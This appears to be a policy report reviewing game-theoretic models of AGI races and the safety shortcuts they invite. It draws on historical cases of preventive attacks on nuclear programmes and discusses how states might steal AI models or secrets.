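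A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where e is their enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. An outside state's enmity need not involve hatred and would depend largely on how the state expected the winner to behave. If the best outcome in the running example, worth 100, is rescaled to 1, a dominated future worth 10 corresponds to an enmity of 0.9, and one worth 60 to 0.4.

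Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But if there are n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has only made its own AI more dangerous. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, two teams both choose complete safety.

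Knowing more about capabilities usually makes matters worse. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

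When all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but if its lead is small, it has to cut safety to avoid being overtaken. If it leads the second team by Δ and the enmity between teams is e, it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4. The second team would have to go below 0.2 to overtake it, and winning with an AI that unsafe is worth no more to the second team than losing to the safer leader.

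In the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one.

In Debs and Monteiro's account of preventive war, transparency about a weapons programme makes an attack on mere suspicion less likely. But transparency can also make a race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is just behind may drop its precautions. An inspection that confirmed a rival was keeping its safety promises, without revealing how advanced its models were, might avoid some of this trade-off.

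Later work suggests that information can also make races safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between states for a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. They also point out that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is far behind may give up. Accurate information would reduce the danger in both cases.

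### When a laggard cuts corners

Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model makes one choice, and then the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), adds an option that governments also have, which is to wait until they understand a technology better. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, with some chance of reaching the next level in each period. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. At the third level a state can deploy the technology without any risk, so a state benefits from waiting if its rival does not finish first.

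The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each. Because e is always below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

A laggard has no reason to cut corners on safety if it would probably lose anyway or could tolerate its rival's victory. Stafford and colleagues think that Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to beat the United States to a new weapon, but that Russia might. The laggard most likely to be reckless is one that badly wants to avoid losing and is close enough to win with a crude version of the technology. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so it would have less reason to gamble.

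Stafford and colleagues prove that, for a range of settings, a race with a leader and a laggard is more dangerous than a tie if enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of the laggard's technology is above a certain threshold. Below that threshold, the tie is more dangerous. If the product is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe and no disaster occurs.

If a leading project pulls away from a capable and hostile rival, the rival might thus become more reckless at first, and give up only once the lead became very large. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes an accident. China remains a capable competitor despite the current American lead, but nobody knows how to convert a lead in months into the model's levels of knowledge, or diplomatic tension into a value for e.

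The effect of theft is just as uncertain. Stafford and colleagues discuss a future in which great powers can no longer keep secrets from one another. They suggest that stolen secrets could make a desperate laggard more careful by bringing it level with the leader, or could turn a hopeless laggard into a capable and reckless competitor. The leader could instead share knowledge openly as part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* presents a related model in which the laggard forgoes one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of technological pre-eminence are high, the size of the gap between the two determines whether this bargain can prevent a race.

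Safety research can also make disaster more likely. The summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed* attributes this to risk compensation: people take more chances once something becomes less dangerous. In one low-enmity case, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys anything while one is ahead, and if they draw level they use only the weaker version. With the paper's settings, a safety improvement that cut the risk per deployment from 21% to 16% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. But the same improvement reduces the danger between bitter enemies who would have deployed anyway.

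Stafford and colleagues find broadly similar results when only the state that caused a disaster suffers from it, when deployment is unsafe even at the highest level of knowledge, and when more than two states compete. In all these cases, they assume that one deployment can end the race for good. They expect quite different results if the race ends because the laggard gives up, with the most corner-cutting around the point where giving up becomes likely.

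*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds close races the most dangerous. In its model, two states each either pause or race towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two are nearly level. The paper's result probably differs from Stafford and colleagues' partly because racing is equally dangerous for a leader and a laggard in this model, so catching up does not give a state access to safer technology.

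Roussel and colleagues also find conditions in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. A leader that slows down for safety may therefore make safety shortcuts more tempting to the laggard. Both states have reason to pause only if both think losing control of superintelligence would be harmful enough. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

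### Whether one country's caution makes a difference

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race as a single choice by each of two countries between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that does less to reduce risk. Exactly one country will develop AGI, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. If both choose the same pace, they have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the payoffs to both fall by c to account for the danger of disaster.

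Accelerating against a slower rival gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting c. If this gain is larger than c, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and each country accelerates whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, the race is a coordination game, in which neither country wants to accelerate alone.

The two kinds of game appear side by side if A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10, with B at 10 in one case and 60 in the other. These are a country's average payoffs:

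| Own pace | Rival's pace | Loser keeps 10 | Loser keeps 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 55 | 80 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 63 | 78 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 27 | 62 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 45 | 70 |

If the loser keeps only 10, a country should accelerate no matter what it expects its rival to do. If the loser keeps 60, a country does better at the baseline pace as long as it trusts its rival to do the same. If it doesn't trust its rival, it should still accelerate, which gives it 70 instead of 62. Letting the loser keep more can remove the temptation to race against a cautious rival, but each country still needs evidence that its rival is being cautious.

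Abraham and colleagues get this result because one accelerated programme is enough to impose the whole cost c on both countries. Once its rival has accelerated, a cautious country gives up its chance of winning without making anyone safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this reasoning. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits behind a credible threat of retaliation survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In the paper's model of an AGI race, waiting does not lower the chance of catastrophe, so the expected damage does not affect the decision to deploy, however large it is.

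An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the result as a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. The shortcut calculation gives a similar result. If the leader's project already had a 20% chance of destroying everything, the value of waiting would fall from 73 to 58.4 and the value of the shortcut from 82 to 65.6, so the outsider would still accept up to 11% added risk.

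A country's caution does matter if two accelerated programmes are more dangerous than one, which is plausible because each could cause its own accident. Suppose that, when the loser keeps 10, a second accelerated programme raised the shared harm from 10 to 30. A country facing an accelerated rival would then get 25 from accelerating and 27 from staying at the baseline pace, so caution would be slightly better.

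Some models rule out such restraint. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state's security equals its own AI capability minus a rivalry coefficient times its rival's capability. If safety work slows capability, competing states cut safety work to the lowest workable level. This result follows almost directly from the formula, which includes no loss from an AI disaster.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Cooperation is easier if AGI is probably far off, because ordinary returns then count for more. In the example where the loser keeps 10, accelerating against a cautious rival gains 8 after subtracting losses from disaster. If there is a 90% chance that AGI will not arrive in a given round, a cautious country needs to earn only about 0.9 more per round than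 it would by accelerating. At 50%, it needs to earn 8 more. This condition fails if accelerating also earns more money before AGI arrives, as it might for a company selling AI.

Cooperation could still survive through a "grim trigger" agreement, under which both countries stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This works only if each can tell when the other has accelerated. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explicitly includes detection speed in its game. If detection is quick, the first country to break an agreement has roughly an even chance of winning the race that follows, but slower detection gives it a longer head start. Suppose that continued cooperation is worth 1, winning is worth 2, losing or catastrophe is worth 0, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. Cheating with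 an even chance of victory is then worth 2 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, less than cooperation. If a longer head start raises the chance of victory to 90%, cheating is worth 1.44, more than cooperation.

### What changes when states can sabotage each other

A state can also improve its position in a race by slowing its rival. In Root's model, the United States and China each choose between cooperation and sabotage. In the simplest version, which they play once, mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth. But the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. In such a game, a state does best by sabotaging a rival that cooperates and worst by cooperating with a rival that sabotages it, and it prefers mutual cooperation to mutual sabotage.

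Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AGI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. Each addition makes competition stronger and the situation less stable. Only the shared risks in the final version could favour cooperation.

An example with invented payoffs illustrates how shared risk might have this effect. Suppose sabotaging a cooperative rival is worth 4, mutual cooperation 3, mutual sabotage 1, and cooperating with a saboteur 0. Suppose also that each sabotage campaign raises the danger of a catastrophe, which lowers each state's payoff by 2 on average. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is then worth 2, less than the 3 from cooperation. Against a rival that sabotages, retaliation is worth −3 and restraint −2, so neither state has a reason to sabotage. But if a wonder weapon raised the reward for sabotaging a cooperative rival from 4 to 10,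 that option would be worth 8 even after accounting for the shared risk, and each state would again have a reason to sabotage a cooperative rival.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, repeated play can support restraint through the threat of future punishment, while in Root's it makes competition worse. Punishment works if the victim can still respond effectively in the next round. If each success makes the next one easier, however, a state has more reason to strike early. This second case seems closer to an intelligence explosion, in which a small lead could quickly become too large for the other side to punish. Unlike acceleration, sabotage may delay dangerous AI, so mutual sabotage could be bad for growth and still leave more time for safety work.

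### What survives changes in the assumptions

The most consistent result is that competitors take fewer risks when losing would harm them less. Lower enmity always reduces the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and never increases it in the version Stafford and colleagues analyse. A smaller difference between winning and losing makes a coordination game more likely in Abraham and colleagues' model and allows a mutual pause under more conditions in Roussel and colleagues'. Shortcuts are also less tempting when they do little to change who wins. By contrast, the effects of a larger lead, more information, repeated play and safer technology all depend on the details of the model, so they give only weak support to a policy of pulling far ahead or publishing everything.

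In most of these models, a country is a single rational decision-maker and giving up safety brings a useful gain in speed. Real AI programmes involve companies, ministries and armed forces with different aims. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that minor accidents could provoke a public backlash and slow a hasty programme. They add that a country might gain more from following than from leading, and that governments may disagree about the risks even when they have the same information.

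There is very little direct evidence of how states would behave in a race to AGI. The modellers mostly chose their numbers for illustration. Roussel and colleagues do base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, but they note that these surveys are highly uncertain. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that the rush to AGI is already leading to cut corners. This is an expert's judgement about AI development and does not measure how governments respond to falling behind.

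Stafford and colleagues offer older examples of governments accepting danger for military advantage. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, though he knew this made an unintended nuclear war more likely. During the Second World War, as the American armed forces rapidly introduced new aircraft, accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

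The Manhattan Project is a more ambiguous example. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Physicists later found flaws in his calculations, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. Fear of a German bomb had helped start the project, but Germany surrendered two months before the test. The desire to use the bomb against Japan and the momentum of a huge programme may explain the decision to go ahead better than a race does. Governments have also sometimes held back. Stafford and colleagues note that major military powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons, partly because they feared accidents.

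In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable AI. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can likewise take more precautions when its lead is larger. But the policy change does not show that Anthropic skipped any particular test. States also face different choices from companies. A state that falls behind could lose its sovereignty, so it might take greater risks than a company would, but it can also negotiate a treaty with its rival, which a company cannot do.

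## What past attacks on nuclear programmes show

Since 1941, many governments have had to decide how to respond to a rival's nuclear weapons programme. Their choices are the closest available evidence on how an outside state might respond to a rival building AGI. A few governments bombed the programme, others planned an attack but called it off, and the Soviet Union stole the technology.

### What predicts an attack

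*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) examines the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Three conditions made states more likely to attack or consider it: earlier violent conflict between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the country with the nuclear programme, and sharply different foreign policy interests.

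Attacks are rare, and most took place during wars that had already begun. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen since 1941. Allied commandos, aircraft and saboteurs attacked Germany's supply of heavy water from occupied Norway between 1942 and 1944. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991. As of January 2012, according to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, only two strikes had come in peacetime, both by Israel: one on Iraq in 1981 and one on Syria in 2007. (This count seems to treat American strikes on Iraq in 1993 and 1998 as part of an unfinished war.)

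Several other governments considered an attack and held back. The main cases in Fuhrmann's survey in which the target had no nuclear weapons, or was only on the verge of having them, are:

| When | Who considered attacking | Target | Partner sought or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1960s | United States | China | Taiwan, for sabotage |
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel | Possibly the Soviet Union |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | South Africa | United States |
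| 1982, 1984 and 1986–87 | India | Pakistan | Israel |
| 1984 | Pakistan | India | None known |
| 1991 | South Korea | North Korea | None known |
| 1994 | United States | North Korea | South Korea |

Some of these plans were nearly carried out. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute. William Perry, the American defence secretary in 1994, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war" to stop North Korea's programme. A diplomatic agreement ended that crisis. Bélanger (2018) finds it puzzling that the United States has so seldom attacked nuclear programmes, given that it has seen the spread of nuclear weapons as a large threat and a great shift in power.

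Past violence is the best documented of the three predictors. If it made no difference, a result as strong as the one in Fuhrmann and Kreps's 2010 study would occur only about once in 200 tries. Fox and colleagues (2020) reran that study's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate, 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The 95% range is wide, from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

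In the 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also report that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. This finding is weak evidence about an attack on an American or Chinese AI project, because no target in the data could retaliate with nuclear weapons. It also doesn't fit well with what leaders have said about their own decisions. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta. George W. Bush thought that destroying Syria's reactor would be easy, but turned down an Israeli request to do it because of the political consequences. Israel then bombed it, so the fear of condemnation affected which country attacked but did not prevent the attack. There may also be too few cases for a statistical test to detect a moderate deterrent effect.

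An American AI project would meet only some of these criteria as a target for China. The two countries fought each other in Korea and their interests diverge, but the United States is a democracy, and every strike that Fuhrmann found on a state without nuclear weapons was against a non-democracy. A leading project in China would fit the criteria more closely. But the pattern may largely reflect the outlook of the United States and Israel, because they carried out many of the attacks. An autocratic government might feel just as threatened by a democratic rival as by an autocratic one.

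### Theft as the laggard's answer

The Soviet Union stole from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, passed on secrets independently of Fuchs. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Only weeks earlier, the CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test.

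David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) estimates that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, so theft saved them perhaps two or three years. The Soviet Union still had to obtain uranium, whose scarcity severely limited the project, and build reactors to turn it into plutonium. It also had physicists good enough to check and use what the spies delivered. In 1951 they tested their own design, which was lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American bomb.

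A state that stole an AI model would still need chips to run it, much as the Soviet Union still needed uranium to build a bomb from a stolen design. Stolen weights would be a finished product, unlike a bomb design, but they would lose their value sooner. The Nagasaki design was still worth having four years after the war, while a stolen model might be out of date within a year.

The theft helped to end the American monopoly without a war, but it also sped up the race. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test within days, and five months later President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. In the 1950s, some prominent Americans called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. An outsider that catches up by stealing may therefore feel safer while the former leader feels less safe.

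The Soviet case is good evidence that a capable state that is behind will steal when it can. It is weaker evidence that such a state will steal instead of attacking, because the Soviet Union had no means of attacking laboratories in New Mexico and Tennessee and so never had to choose.

### Why the United States let China build the bomb

In the early 1960s China met all three conditions that predict an attack. It had fought the United States in Korea, it was a dictatorship, and the two countries opposed each other across Asia. President Kennedy worried that a nuclear-armed China would become more aggressive because of its ideology. According to Fuhrmann, he seriously considered using force, with options ranging from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons.

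In "Whether to 'Strangle the Baby in the Cradle'" (2000/01), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used American archives to reconstruct the US decision not to attack China's nuclear programme. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about joint action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. The following year Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much, that China would probably be cautious with it, and that bombing would only delay the programme. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, and China tested one a month later.

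Strong fear among a government's leaders was thus not enough to cause an attack. After close study, officials expected a Chinese bomb to do less harm than they had first thought, and they still saw high military risks in a strike. The approaching presidential election may also have mattered, because Johnson was presenting himself as the candidate of peace.

American analysts also misread China's programme. They expected a later first test and a plutonium bomb. China used enriched uranium, so an attack on the reactor the analysts suspected of producing plutonium would have left the material for the first bomb untouched. Outsiders could similarly misjudge a secretive AI project if they watched its largest data centre and missed a new algorithm.

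### Whether bombing Osirak delayed Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had sold to Iraq, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several nuclear bombs and destroyed Israel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected Osirak under its safeguards for civilian nuclear facilities. This did not reassure Israel, which had fought Iraq in earlier wars.

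Those who consider the raid a success point out that Iraq lost the centrepiece of its nuclear programme and that France refused to help the programme further. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Although grossly inefficient, that programme brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability within a decade. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief for International Security, she adds that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how for a later reactor that inspectors would not monitor, rather than to make plutonium for weapons there.

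Both sides can accept most of these facts and still disagree, because they make different assumptions about what Iraq would have done without the raid. The same attack can also delay a bomb and make it more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the raid there was a 30% chance that Iraq would commit to building a weapon, which would then take eight years. If the raid raised the chance to 90% and the time to twelve years, Israel gained four years but tripled the chance that Iraq would try to build a bomb.

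A foreign attack on a leading AI company could have a similar political effect. A government that had left AGI to private firms might take over the project, give it military protection and make finishing it its top priority.

The 1981 raid also drove Iraq's programme into hiding, which made it harder to follow. When the United States bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991, some escaped damage partly because American planners did not know they existed or where they were. The war and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

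### What covert sabotage achieved

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. It changed how fast they spun while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Journalists and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility.

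Estimates of the delay range from almost nothing to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, calculated in December 2010 that the worm might have destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. In 2012 David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported that internal American estimates put the delay at 18 months to two years, and that other experts were doubtful. Ivanka Barzashka argued in the *RUSI Journal* in 2013 that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium kept growing throughout the period. The worm could still have slowed that growth, but nobody outside Iran knows how fast its engineers would have installed working machines without it.

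Stuxnet was part of a longer campaign. Horschig's *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations since 2007 that observers attribute to Israel. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and drones struck military and nuclear-related sites from 2021. Horschig calls covert force a third option, which governments consider when diplomacy seems ineffective and open war unwise. She thinks cheap drones and cyber weapons have made this option available to more states. Writing before the strikes of 2025, she found no major increase in such attacks worldwide, but saw early signs of one.

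The campaign did not stop Iran. In April 2021, two days after sabotage at Natanz that Iran blamed on Israel, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. Sabotage was not the only cause of Iran's advance, and Horschig puts much of the blame on the American withdrawal in 2018 from the agreement that had limited the programme. But the attackers suffered little in return. American officials blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks and a Saudi oil company, but for more than a decade the sabotage did not lead to open war. An outside state that wanted to slow an AI project might accept a short and uncertain delay if it expected to suffer as little, since it could try again.

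### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the press suggested, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran. That changed in 2024, when Israel and Iran twice exchanged direct attacks. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and armed forces. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, the main sites of the enrichment programme.

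Officials immediately disagreed about the damage. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the facilities. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was closer to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could begin enriching some uranium again within months.

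The estimates differed partly because the officials were measuring different things. Rebuilding a large enrichment industry would take years, but Iran might need much less time to make a few bombs. Before the attacks it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors could not establish what had happened to this stock. The attacks had destroyed much of the equipment that inspectors could see, but in July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which halted inspections for the time being.

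Iran responded to the American strikes by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed a day later. It did not start the regional war that many people had feared. But the strikes did not settle the dispute, and a government that relies on force to delay a rival may have to keep using it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in 2026.

The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American strikes could set a precedent that other nuclear-armed powers would use to justify preventive attacks. It also expected some American partners to lose confidence in American guarantees and so become more interested in having their own nuclear deterrents. If a norm against preventive attack protects AI projects at all, the strikes on Iran have probably weakened it. They are much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack a superpower, since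 Iran was far weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons.

### Who attacks, and when it works

The attackers in the peacetime cases already had nuclear weapons and used force to stop a weaker state from getting them. This resembles what Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely cause of a preventive war over AGI, a state attacking to preserve its monopoly. An outsider attacking the leading AI project would be in the opposite position. The Allied attacks in Norway are a better match for that position, because many Allied scientists believed that Germany was ahead. But Britain was already fighting an all-out war with Germany, so attacking one more factory carried no additional risk of war.

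No state has clearly attacked a nuclear-armed country to stop its nuclear programme, though some have considered it. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities during their border conflict in 1969, five years after China's first test. Libya looked for partners to attack Israel's Dimona reactor in 1981 and found none. Iraq fired missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed, but the United States and its allies were already attacking Iraq, and Israel had been nuclear-armed for more than twenty years.

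These cases are too few to establish that such attacks never happen. Suppose there have been three serious occasions: the American debate about the Soviet Union in the 1950s and the Soviet and Libyan plans. If each had a 30% chance of ending in an attack, there was still about a 34% chance (0.7³) that none would. Nor does a nuclear arsenal prevent every kind of attack. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, but both wars were over limited territory.

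Governments considering an attack often looked for a partner and usually failed to get one. Khrushchev showed no interest in Kennedy's approach, the United States turned down the Soviet Union over South Africa, and Iran rejected an Israeli proposal in 1977 for joint strikes on Iraq. Iran's own aircraft damaged the Osirak reactor three years later, after Iraq had invaded. In 2025 Israel got American help, which it needed to reach the deeply buried plant at Fordow. A state that wanted to attack a leading AI project might also have to act alone, especially if other outsiders hoped to benefit without sharing the risk.

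Across 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes achieved less, often because the attackers missed their targets or did not know where to find them. Attackers did best when they struck early, while the programme still depended on one or two facilities. But an early strike is the hardest to justify, because the threat is still remote. Fuhrmann and Kreps note that Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work in one place, while Iran, probably having learned from them, spread its programme across several sites and trained people who could rebuild it.

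How the target reacts may also depend on how advanced its programme is. The International Security brief suggests, as a hypothesis, that a state with little nuclear infrastructure may give up after an attack because starting again would cost too much. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly, and it has a large investment to protect and a new reason to want a deterrent. If the hypothesis carries over to AI, an attack on the leading project, which is by definition among the most advanced, would be more likely to make its government more determined than to make it give up.

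### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

States have attacked officially civilian nuclear facilities that they believed could also serve a military purpose. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor, and Iraq bombed a power station that Iran was building at Bushehr. Selling products to the public may therefore not protect an AI laboratory from attack. Other countries' dependence on those products may protect it more. Few foreigners lost anything when Osirak was destroyed, but an attack on a major AI company could disrupt businesses in dozens of countries, including the attacker's partners.

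AI is also harder to destroy than a reactor, because a company can keep copies of a model's weights in several places and run them on whatever chips survive. The researchers who made the model could move to another site. An attack might therefore interrupt the training of the next model without destroying the existing one.

A short delay could help an attacker more in AI than in the nuclear cases. Israel wanted to keep the bomb from its enemies for decades, so a one-year setback was a poor result. An AI challenger about seven months behind the leader could catch up during a seven-month delay if its own progress continued. So the modest delays in the nuclear record are weaker evidence against attacking AI projects than they first appear, at least for a close competitor.

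Outsiders would find it harder to time an attack on an AI project than on a nuclear programme. A nuclear test is unmistakable, and seismographs or air samples can detect it from far away. Recognisable steps also come before it, such as fuelling a reactor or enriching uranium past a certain level. No government has defined an equivalent for AGI that its rivals accept. An outsider might wait too long because no single advance looked decisive, or mistake an ordinary product for a decisive advance and attack it. A leader that wanted to reassure others would also have no agreed line to promise not to cross.

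Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that threats of sabotage can provide stable deterrence only if countries can see into and disrupt each other's AI projects. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They think both conditions probably hold while training requires many thousands of advanced chips, but this could change. Security in the leading projects would also have to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough to let foreign governments watch and sabotage the work. Nuclear history offers little guidance on whether anyone can maintain that balance, because states that were attacked usually tried to hide and protect their programmes better.

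An outsider might also accept risks over AGI that governments refused to take over the bomb, if it expected AGI to give its owner far more control over other countries than nuclear weapons have. A government whose rival gets the bomb can still hope to deter it, and nuclear weapons have not been very useful for coercion. Fuhrmann cites an analysis of more than 200 coercive threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which nuclear-armed states won concessions no more often than other states. The United States did not come to govern the world during its four-year nuclear monopoly. The American officials who looked closely at China's programme in 1964 found reasons to be less afraid, but it is unclear whether a close look at an intelligence explosion would have the same effect.

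Researchers can also study only the cases they know about. American archives have revealed a great deal about plans to attack China, while comparable Chinese and Russian records are mostly closed. If researchers knew of 25 serious plans, five of which led to attacks, one plan in five would appear to have led to an attack. If another 25 abandoned plans remained secret, the true share would be one in ten. Covert sabotage produces the opposite error, making attacks look rarer than they are, because a victim may mistake it for an accident and never report it.

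A list of attacks also omits the programmes that never began. Some governments may have decided not to seek the bomb because they expected an attack, and the list would not show that the threat had worked. The known cases therefore come disproportionately from governments that went ahead despite the danger, perhaps because they thought their rivals would not act or because they wanted the weapon badly. Governments and companies are already building advanced AI for commercial reasons, often without considering whether a foreign state might attack them, so they might respond to a threat differently from the governments in the nuclear cases.

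## What is known about the theft of AI models and secrets

The best-documented thefts from American AI companies look more like commercial spying than like the Soviet operation against the Manhattan Project. A Google engineer copied designs for AI data centres and tried to start a company based on them. American AI companies say Chinese competitors used false accounts to collect a model's answers and trained their own models on them. Neither method gave anyone a copy of a leading model.

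### What an outsider can take

| What the outsider takes | What it gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of one model | Chips to run it, engineers to adapt it |
| Technical secrets, such as training methods or data-centre designs | Cheaper or faster development of its own models | Chips, data and engineers for a full training run |
| A model's outputs | Some of the model's skills, through distillation | A fairly good model of its own, and chips to train it |
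| Advanced chips | Computing power for any model | Electricity, and good models or methods |

Stealing a model's weights saves a thief the most work, because training a model takes far more chips than running a copy of it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold the model and perhaps 20 could run it. A thief with 20,000 H100s could then run 1,000 copies, while a leader with a million could run 50,000. The thief's AI would be just as good as the leader's, but in an intelligence explosion, where the AI does the research, the leader would soon pull ahead again because it could run 50 times as many copies.

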